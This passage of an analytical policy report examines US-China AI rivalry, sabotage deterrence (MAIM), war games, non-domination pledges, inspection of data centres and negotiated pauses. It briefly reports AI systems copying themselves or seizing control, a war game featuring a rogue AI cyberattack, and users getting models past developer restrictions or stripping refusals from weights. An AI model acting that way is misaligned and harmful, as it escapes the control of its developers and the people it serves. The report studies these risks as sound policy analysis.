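Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would be very slow and expensive, and would make the project less competitive. In the discussion below Wildeford and Delaney's article, the defender of MAIM suggests that states that value stability might agree to keep their chips concentrated even when they no longer need to. Such a state would be deliberately leaving its most valuable industry open to attack, and its voters might not understand why.

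Better algorithms are a more lasting problem for a saboteur, because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls to an eighth in two years, so a developer that lost seven-eighths of its chips could, two years later, use the rest to train a model as good as the one it had been about to build.

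Whether a two-year delay achieves the sabotage's purpose depends on what the attacker feared. If it feared domination by the rival, the delay may be enough, because its own AI will have improved and the rival will have lost its lead. If it feared that the rival would lose control of its AI, the delay has only postponed the danger. After two years, smaller companies and other countries could build the same system with fewer chips, and the attacker would have more projects to watch.

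Automated research could further shorten the delay caused by sabotage if AI systems found better algorithms faster than people do. The AI systems would still need chips to run on, so a saboteur could slow the research by attacking data centres, but this would not erase ideas that researchers already know.

### Whether the response would stay limited

MAIM also requires the victim of sabotage to accept its loss or respond mildly. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and leave the American project alone.

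Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats to retaliate for attacks on the power grid as evidence that vague red lines work. If such threats stop China from attacking the grid, they may also stop it from attacking data centres, which is a difficulty for their argument. For mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to succeed, sabotage must do enough damage to stop a project that the United States considers vital, but not enough to provoke heavy retaliation, and few attacks may meet both conditions.

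Attacks higher on the escalation ladder are even easier to misread. China's intercontinental missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one coming would struggle to believe it carried an ordinary explosive. Delaney adds that AI data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so a strike on them may seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

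The two sides would probably disagree about who had started the conflict. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because the superpowers took decades to learn to live with the threat of it, went through several dangerous crises on the way, and may not have that long to adjust to AI.

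It would also help if the victim's leaders could give way without looking weak. Delaney suggests that the United States could claim to be slowing down because of its own worries about safety. It might be more willing to slow down if China agreed to do the same, and he thinks China would probably agree if it were frightened enough to attack. But American hawks might prefer to fight, and Washington might think China was bluffing, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

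Delaney estimates a 60 percent or so chance that the United States would back down if China expected to lose its power and began serious sabotage. Multiplying this by his estimates for those two earlier steps, 70 and 60 percent, gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would describe events correctly. He calls this the chance that AI development slows by at least six months, but his second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percentage points cover the cases in which China sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to back down, when the danger of war is greatest.

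Delaney published his review in December 2025, three months after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, so they had not seen it when they wrote.

### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

RAND researchers have since proposed almost the opposite of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty that it could retaliate, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, a reassurance that would need support from other measures. He also wants the United States to disperse, hide and fortify its data centres so that no single attack could disable them all. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress.

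Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, as he expects. A state that fell slightly behind would then have time to respond and no reason to panic. If research accelerated suddenly, his approach would leave that state facing a rival it could neither match nor stop. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

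Fortification also takes years, and rivals can watch it happen. A Chinese government that expected American data centres to be out of reach by 2030 would have a reason to sabotage them in 2029, just as a declining state may prefer to fight early. To avoid this, both countries would have to protect their projects at about the same pace, which would be difficult when neither could see how far the other had got.

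Resilience also does not help with loss of control, because a data centre that can survive a foreign attack is harder for foreigners to shut down if its owners no longer can. Mazarr's plan therefore suits governments that mainly fear surprise attack, while MAIM suits those that fear a runaway system and trust themselves to recognise one.

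## What governments and war games show so far

If the theory is right, we should see governments that take superintelligence seriously racing to build it, watching their rivals closely and preparing to stop them. American leaders talk about winning a race, while Chinese leaders talk more about putting AI to use. Neither government has publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects.

### American policy since 2024

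The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has come closest to acting as the theory predicts, though it cannot commit the government to anything. Rendall and colleagues quote its 2024 proposal for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with the leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority.

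President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the race to private companies. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes the foreword, in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan is about cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad, though it also supports research on how to control AI systems. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is meant to speed up scientific discovery by giving government laboratories better AI, not to build AGI.

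The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 also puts speed first, on the premise that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. The strategy concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly anyone builds superintelligence.

In July 2026, Trump said America's goal must be to "dominate the future", according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026). In September, he said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He also argued that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

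None of these statements defines winning. Trump could mean selling the most AI, having the strongest armed forces or building superintelligence. His trade policy suggests that he does not see the race as a matter of survival. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if it gave the government a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That argument makes sense in a long commercial contest, but not if China might soon use the chips to build a system that could subdue the United States.

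Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, organised a planning exercise on an AI arms race with China. Officials considered trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI.

### What the CNAS report proposes

The most explicit American discussion of attacking a Chinese project comes from outside the government, in Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in late August 2026. Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, considers what the United States could do if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI or let China reach it first.

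Besides diplomacy, he discusses three ways to intervene:

| Option | Stokes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Steal or reverse engineer the technology | China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify it, but American spies have not been organised for such work for decades |
| Sabotage the system by infiltration or cyberattack | It might not provoke large-scale retaliation |
| Bomb the data centres, possibly before China has AGI | It is the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate |

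Stokes wants the government to find out whether these options are feasible, and he recommends a scenario exercise on intervening. He does not recommend an attack. At an online event on 3 September, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack. Planners would also have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

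Some press accounts presented this study of options as a call for action. Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the same passage but introduces it as something the United States "should" do, and its headline presents the bombing as Stokes's advice.

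A study of this kind does not mean an attack is likely. American officials studied strikes on China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against them. But this newer study could alarm Beijing, especially since "laggard state" currently describes China better than the United States. A Chinese planner could apply the same list of options to American data centres.

### Chinese reactions to the report

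The Communist Party newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The article noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas could reach official policy by a similar route. It also accused CNAS of floating a "preemptive strike", although bombing a project before it produced AGI would be preventive rather than preemptive.

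The Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), accused CNAS of pushing technological competition towards a shooting war. The headline's opening phrase, meaning "reckless in the extreme", probably came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who had called strikes on Chinese data centres "the height of recklessness".

These articles are evidence of how Chinese media see American intentions, but they are not statements of government policy. Global Times described the proposal as part of an American effort to hold China back. It did not mention the danger that an American AI might escape control. It called for more international cooperation on AI and did not threaten American data centres in return.

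The reaction is discouraging for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rivals will come to accept threats of sabotage as a normal part of deterrence, but Global Times treated even a study of strikes as illegitimate. If Chinese leaders agree, an American threat might anger them without making them more cautious. They could still see a Chinese threat against an American project as self-defence.

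### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese policy documents are much more about using AI than about building superintelligence. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to direct AI development towards practical applications.

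Many Chinese companies have similar priorities. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that Zhipu earns over 60 percent of its revenue from helping businesses use AI. It argues that China competes mainly on price, quantity and speed of adoption, and seldom on having the best model. This fits Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

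Other analysts see more ambition in China. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, judged in its *AGI Memo* (2025) that American models were better but that China was better organised to pursue AGI in terms of national ambition, adoption and infrastructure. The Politburo called for attention to AGI as early as April 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence.

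Some of this evidence is ambiguous. The Chinese term the Politburo used for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include today's chatbots. Liang and Wu have investors and recruits to impress, just as American executives do. High adoption and plentiful electricity would help China whether it wanted superintelligence or a more productive economy.

American export controls may also partly explain China's focus on deployment. A country that cannot get enough advanced chips has good reason to make the most of smaller models, and its priorities could change if its own chip makers caught up. A secret programme would also not appear in public documents. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project until it had used the bomb. The documents are therefore fairly good evidence of China's present priorities, but poor evidence of how China would respond if an American company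 appeared close to superintelligence.

### How China discusses loss of control

Some Chinese officials and scientists discuss loss of control directly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, lists among future risks AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. In March 2024, Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing, and both groups agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Fully automated AI research could easily breach that limit.

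Xi has also warned of unprecedented risks from AI and called for systems that are safe, reliable and controllable. But "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including that foreign suppliers cannot cut off the technology. A promise of controllable AI therefore does not always mean that operators will keep control of the system.

These warnings are also mostly about AI in general, including Chinese AI. Someone in Beijing could fear both uncontrolled AI and American dominance without seeing the two together as a reason to attack an American project. The fear of uncontrolled AI might even be a reason to work with the Americans.

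### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) retells a CNN story of 18 September about a different danger. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, according to which a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, but the claim was false.

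Biddle stresses that the model in this incident was under direct human supervision, and contrasts the case with the attention people give to rogue AI. The incident was also not part of a race to superintelligence, and neither country was trying to stop the other's AI project.

His headline also implies that an interception would probably have led to war, but a similar confrontation in 1993 did not. The United States suspected a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and its navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the suspected chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. China had agreed to that search, and boarding a ship by force would have been riskier. Still, the *Yinhe* case shows that bad intelligence can cause a crisis even when AI is not involved.

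The 2026 incident suggests how a government could misjudge a rival's AI project. Intelligence agencies would probably use language models to sort through evidence about foreign laboratories, and an analyst in a hurry might again trust a false conclusion. That mistake would also be harder to correct, because inspectors would need far more access and time to establish what a data centre had been doing than to open the containers on a ship.

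### What happens in war games

Nobody has faced a real crisis over superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to act one out in war games. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Game | Players | Situation | Times played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A committee of senior American officials | China launches a crash programme to build AGI | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | A committee of senior American officials | AI agents carry out a cyberattack around the world | 4 |
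| Viral Uplift | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | 10 |
| European exercises | 15 to 20 senior officials per game, acting as a cabinet | A crisis involving misuse of AI | 3 |
| Intelligence Rising | Leaders of governments and AI companies | An AI race lasting several years | 43 |

RAND ran or helped to run the first four, and it reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has held hundreds of such simulations.

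The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to the security dilemma. In this game, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players act as the president's senior advisers. They first learn from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because, it claims, it has crossed the AGI threshold. The players have to recommend a response.

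The players' advice depended strongly on whether they expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures, and gave more thought to measures that could destabilise relations with China. This supports the theory's claim that the belief matters even before anyone knows whether it is true.

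But the two fears led to different recommendations. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat both fears as reasons to stop a rival, but in this game the fear of losing control tended to make players more willing to cooperate.

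*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND game in which players had to respond to a cyberattack before they could be sure who was behind it. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to work well. RAND used different players each time it ran the game, so the difficulty did not come from one unusual group.

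Some other exercises are less relevant because their crises are not about stopping a rival. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the pandemic game. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. A 2025 Canadian workshop, described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, concluded that governments should prepare for many possibilities, including superintelligence within five years.

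Intelligence Rising, a game from a separate group of researchers, lets people play China's leaders, unlike Two Moonshots. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 games. Races often made the situation less stable, and cybersecurity was important. Players also reached international agreements, though these often came under strain. The findings rely on the impressions of the people who ran the games, so they don't provide reliable rates of sabotage, war or agreement. RAND's published findings don't provide these rates either, because they focus on what players discussed and recommended.

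### Why the games are weak evidence

Even exact counts would be weak evidence after so few games. If a third of all possible groups playing Two Moonshots would choose sabotage, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that none of six groups did.

Game designers also settle questions that a real government would have to answer. Two Moonshots assumes that China has started its programme, and no Chinese player can slow it down, offer a deal or retaliate. Players may be bolder than real officials because they know nobody will die if they make a mistake, or more cautious because colleagues are watching. Western participants playing Chinese leaders are a poor guide to Beijing's behaviour.

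RAND's Rich Girven says the goal of its games is preparedness, not prediction. The games are more useful for learning what officials would need in a crisis than for predicting one. Players in Two Moonshots wanted a quick way to judge whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage, and players in Robot Insurgency wanted faster ways to identify an attacker. Governments could prepare to meet both needs without knowing how likely a crisis is.

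Mathematical models have a similar weakness. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Any such model's predictions depend on the choices and payoffs assumed for the two countries. In the trust dilemma, for example, a modest change in the payoffs can determine whether a government races or holds back.

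### What governments have actually done

Spying on AI companies, the lowest step on the MAIM escalation ladder, already happens. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing the company's AI secrets. But he was setting up his own company in China, so the case looks at least as much like commercial theft as a contest between states.

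There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence, though some may have tried covertly. Governments have openly attacked data centres, but during a war. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that after Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

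By late 2026, the rivalry and suspicion were real, though ordinary commercial and military competition could explain most of them. Some Americans outside government wanted officials to plan for an attack. The later steps were still forecasts. No government had publicly concluded that a rival's AI project threatened its survival, or attacked one for that reason. The most direct evidence of how officials might decide came from people responding to fictional crises.

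## How states could reassure each other

Two governments that fear each other's AI projects have options besides threats. They can address the fear of domination by promising not to use AI to endanger each other's survival, and the fear that someone will lose control of an AI by working together on safety. Limits on what either side builds could address both fears, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

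### Promises not to dominate

Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI would make that easy. They argue that restraint serves American interests, because a preventive war with a country almost as strong would badly harm the United States even if it won. They also point to the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

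One obstacle already described has been called the "power shift problem", in which a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may seem trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. Another is the "type shift problem", in which a country's intentions can change because new leaders take over or the old ones grow more ambitious.

A country could try to overcome these obstacles with a costly signal or a foreclosure guarantee. With a costly signal, it accepts a loss, or the risk of one, to make its promise more believable. A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making domination very difficult or impossible, even if a later government wants it.

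Spending money up front does little to reassure a rival. Suppose the United States spent $50 billion purely to show goodwill. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would be at least as willing to spend it, because it would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war. To reassure China, the cost to the United States has to be higher if it breaks its word than if it keeps it.

### Why a public pledge can fail

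A public pledge meets that condition, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Let *m* be the cost of breaking the pledge and *V* what an aggressive government would gain from domination. In Patell and Guest's model, such a government keeps its pledge only if:

*m* ≥ *V*

If a government values domination at 50 and its country's reputation at 10, it gains 40 overall by breaking a pledge not to seek domination. A Chinese planner who expects this has no reason to be reassured, and doubling the reputational loss to 20 would not change that. The pledge is also weak evidence of the government's intentions, because an aggressive government would make the same pledge to gain time.

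Advanced AI could make states' promises to each other harder to trust. It raises the gain from domination, and a state that no longer needs allies or trading partners has less to lose by offending them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest think a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling the world by force is less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but probably not enough to stop it from breaking the promise.

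This is the hardest case, in which China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it. A less certain China needs less reassurance. Suppose, as before, that China would attack only if it saw more than a 40 percent chance of being dominated. Suppose also that it sees a 70 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall chance is about 45 percent, so China attacks. If a pledge lowers just the last figure to 70 percent, the overall chance falls to 39 percent and China holds back. If China were certain of the first two steps, the pledge would have to cut the last figure from 80 percent to 40.

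The pledge may not have to last forever. If China expects to catch up within a few years, it only needs to believe the pledge until then.

Patell and Guest write about American promises, but Washington would want similar ones from Beijing. China has no independent legislature that could hold its leader to a pledge, so most of the penalty for breaking one would have to come from abroad.

### Making promises harder to break

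Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a first strike by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. Patell and Guest point to an earlier bill that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an AI cyberattack, which could involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

The Pentagon could also declare that it would use any secret weapons developed with AI only in response to aggression. But doing so would tell rivals that such weapons might be coming.

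Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' specifications, much like the rule that Delaney suggested. This has some value as a signal, but it is not a guarantee, because users often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. Even a model that would never help design a weapon could make a scientific discovery that leads to one.

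Patell and Guest also explore some more speculative ideas:

- **Escrow:** The United States houses many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. If it breaks its promise, the host seizes or destroys them.
- **Active shields:** Weapons contain devices that stop them from firing unless an enemy has attacked.
- **Automatic degradation:** A first strike triggers the locking or destruction of some of the attacker's own important assets.

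Escrow does not depend on angry voters, but the chips might be worth little to a country that AI had made immensely rich. The United States might also take them back by force, although it would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target. Active shields would give each government a reason to look for ways to fool the sensors. A weapon that switches itself off when it enters a rival's territory would be harder to fool, because it only has to determine its own location.

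The nearest precedent for automatic punishment is the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on other countries to apply it.

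### Whether sharing safety methods calms a rival

Some safety methods do little to help a rival compete. For example, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation does not make the warhead more powerful. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the locks on American weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

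The two are harder to separate in AI. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the technique then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to a company or an army. Under the payoffs given earlier, a government that grows more confident in its control of AI may also become more willing to race.

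Governments could start by sharing methods that help a rival notice danger. These include tests for deception, ways of isolating a model during testing, and reports on past accidents. Sharing even these carries some risk, since a test that exposes a weakness can help a developer fix it and move faster. But if the rival would have raced anyway, sharing them at least makes an accident less likely.

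### Whether foreign governments would believe outside evaluators

Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" began by proposing to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised to match it. Such evaluators would know far more than a visitor who reads a few selected documents, but a Chinese official might not trust an American organisation whose access depends on an American company.

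Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an American system is safe. If an evaluator passes 95 percent of safe systems and only 10 percent of unsafe ones, a pass should raise Beijing's estimate to about 90 percent. But if Beijing suspects that the company chooses what the evaluator sees, and that 60 percent of unsafe systems would therefore pass, a pass should raise its estimate to only about 61 percent.

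Rivals have sometimes reassured each other by exchanging inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years watching the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and inspectors from Moscow watched an American plant in Utah. They could do this without learning how to build a better missile. AI evaluators, by contrast, would have to run the system and study how it behaves, which would reveal a good deal about it. They would also need to know that the laboratory was not keeping a more dangerous model somewhere else.

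### What inspectors could check

Hardware is easier to inspect than intentions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a scheme called Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) outlines. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only at audited sites.

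| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow them from the factory and count them on site | Chips that left the factory before tracking began |
| Declared data centres | Visits, cameras, building plans and records of data traffic | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Large training runs | Power meters and analysis of what the chips are doing | Training spread across many small sites |
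| Hidden data centres | Satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records | Small, underwater or well-disguised sites |
| Algorithms and small experiments | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most of it, if researchers keep quiet |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. It also finds chip tracking more promising than searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing data centres with their building plans, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites. This could rule out a hidden room full of undeclared chips.

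Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model together, they repeatedly calculate and exchange results, about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and looked for this cycle with a method used in sonar to track a tone that drifts in pitch. The method needs only two power readings a second, and the meter can be outside the data centre operator's control. With five minutes of readings and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide.

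Of the eight ways of hiding tested next, only wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle was effective against the method. The strongest version hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93 to 267 percent more computing power to produce an equally good model.

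These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data centre. The meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot separate AI training from work such as climate simulation. Even at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors checking 100 sites a day would get a false alarm about every ten days.

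Automated research poses a further difficulty. Kimpson and his colleagues treat running a finished model as the innocent activity that could conceal training, but AI agents that do research are finished models too. Inspectors therefore could not distinguish research from customer service with a power meter or a satellite. They would need some record of the data entering and leaving the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would tap a cluster's network connections and capture its traffic for later checks in a way both sides could trust, though inspectors could use it only on clusters they had found.

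### What inspectors would miss

Hidden sites are probably the weakest point of any agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that as a violation needs less computing power, finding hidden capacity is the first task to become unmanageable. Better algorithms contribute to this problem by reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

In the trust dilemma with the earlier payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too. Suppose it is 60 percent sure and then meters China's declared data centres for a day without an alarm. If a cheating China would certainly train at a declared site, and the meter detects 87 percent of cheating there, American confidence rises to 92 percent. But if a cheating China would use a hidden site four times out of five, the same result raises confidence only to about 64 percent, and the United States should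 still race. A better search for hidden sites would then help more than a better meter, which would barely raise that figure.

An agreement could also restrict research itself, including research on ways to train a model across many scattered sites, because success would make the agreement harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance, especially inside the countries that sign. Some research needs no visible equipment, so interviews and whistleblower protections might expose a large secret programme but probably not three people working at a whiteboard. American inspectors would have less reason to expect whistleblowers in China, where an employee who revealed a state secret could go to prison.

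### Openness and secrecy

Evidence that reassures a rival can also help it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because a country open enough to prove its compliance may be too exposed to be safe. In AI, an inspector who learned how a laboratory trained its models could take the method home. A full list of data centres would also give a rival a list of targets, which is a problem if governments are threatening sabotage under MAIM.

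Disclosure would carry different risks for the United States and China. American laboratories have more advanced methods to protect. China might worry more about revealing how many chips it has, because a low number would expose its weakness and a high one would show Washington where its export controls were failing.

Power meters look attractive partly because they would let a foreign inspector learn that a site was probably training a model without learning which model or how. They would suit verifying a limit on large training runs, but they could not show that a laboratory had stopped improving its algorithms.

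### Slowing down alone or together

In his essay, Amodei also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress and for countries to cooperate. The usual objection is that if one country slows down, the other catches up. Trump made a version of this objection in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how long a country could pause AI development before a rival catches up. In his model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country that stops alone therefore still gives up its lead, but its pause also slows its rival.

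If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each could cheat. Gan finds that an agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement gets harder to sustain over time because the stock of chips keeps growing. In his main example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, though nobody is using it to build better AI, so a follower that cheats late can catch up much faster than one that cheats at the start.

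The agreement needs the follower's catch-up time to stay above about 6.9 months. It begins at 12 months, passes that limit in month 18.9 and is down to 5.7 months by month 24. Other assumptions give different deadlines:

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
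| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Safety research prolongs an agreement to pause AI development because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Sharing that research may therefore reassure a rival more during a pause than during a race. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

The figures are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs, and a country might put a very different value on avoiding a catastrophe. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It also suggests that governments could push those dates back by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. China might refuse such a limit while it has fewer chips. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement would therefore become harder to keep if China's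 chip industry caught up.

### A joint project or a negotiated halt

Governments could build advanced AI together or agree not to build it for a while. A joint project would offer each country a share of the benefits and let its own scientists see how safe the system was. If it replaced the national projects, it would also remove the need to finish before a rival.

A joint American and Chinese project to build superintelligence would be hard to arrange. Each country would have to trust that the other had no secret project using what its scientists learned from the joint work. The partners would also have to decide who could give the AI orders, who kept the weights and what happened if one of them withdrew. Countries left outside, such as Russia or India, might fear a joint system more than one built by either country alone. And if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building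 one together would still be dangerous.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the industry, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government would take the first risk, and the plan failed.

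A halt requires less trust than a joint project, because the two countries would not have to run anything together or share their best methods. It would address both fears while it lasted. But it would delay medical and economic benefits, and each country could suspect that it favored the other. China might think a halt would preserve the American lead, and the United States might think it would give China time to build more chips.

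The parties would also need a way to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, perhaps the closest model. The treaty ran for 15 years, had detailed inspection rules and let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In an AI agreement, six months' notice would give the other side time to restart its own work. A country that planned to cheat would not give notice, though, so a hidden project is a greater danger than the exit clause.

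A halt looks more practical than a joint project as a first step. It could begin with the largest training runs, which inspectors have the best chance of detecting, and the partners could decide about a joint project after some experience of checking each other. The halt would have to come before better algorithms made dangerous systems cheap enough to build in secret.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

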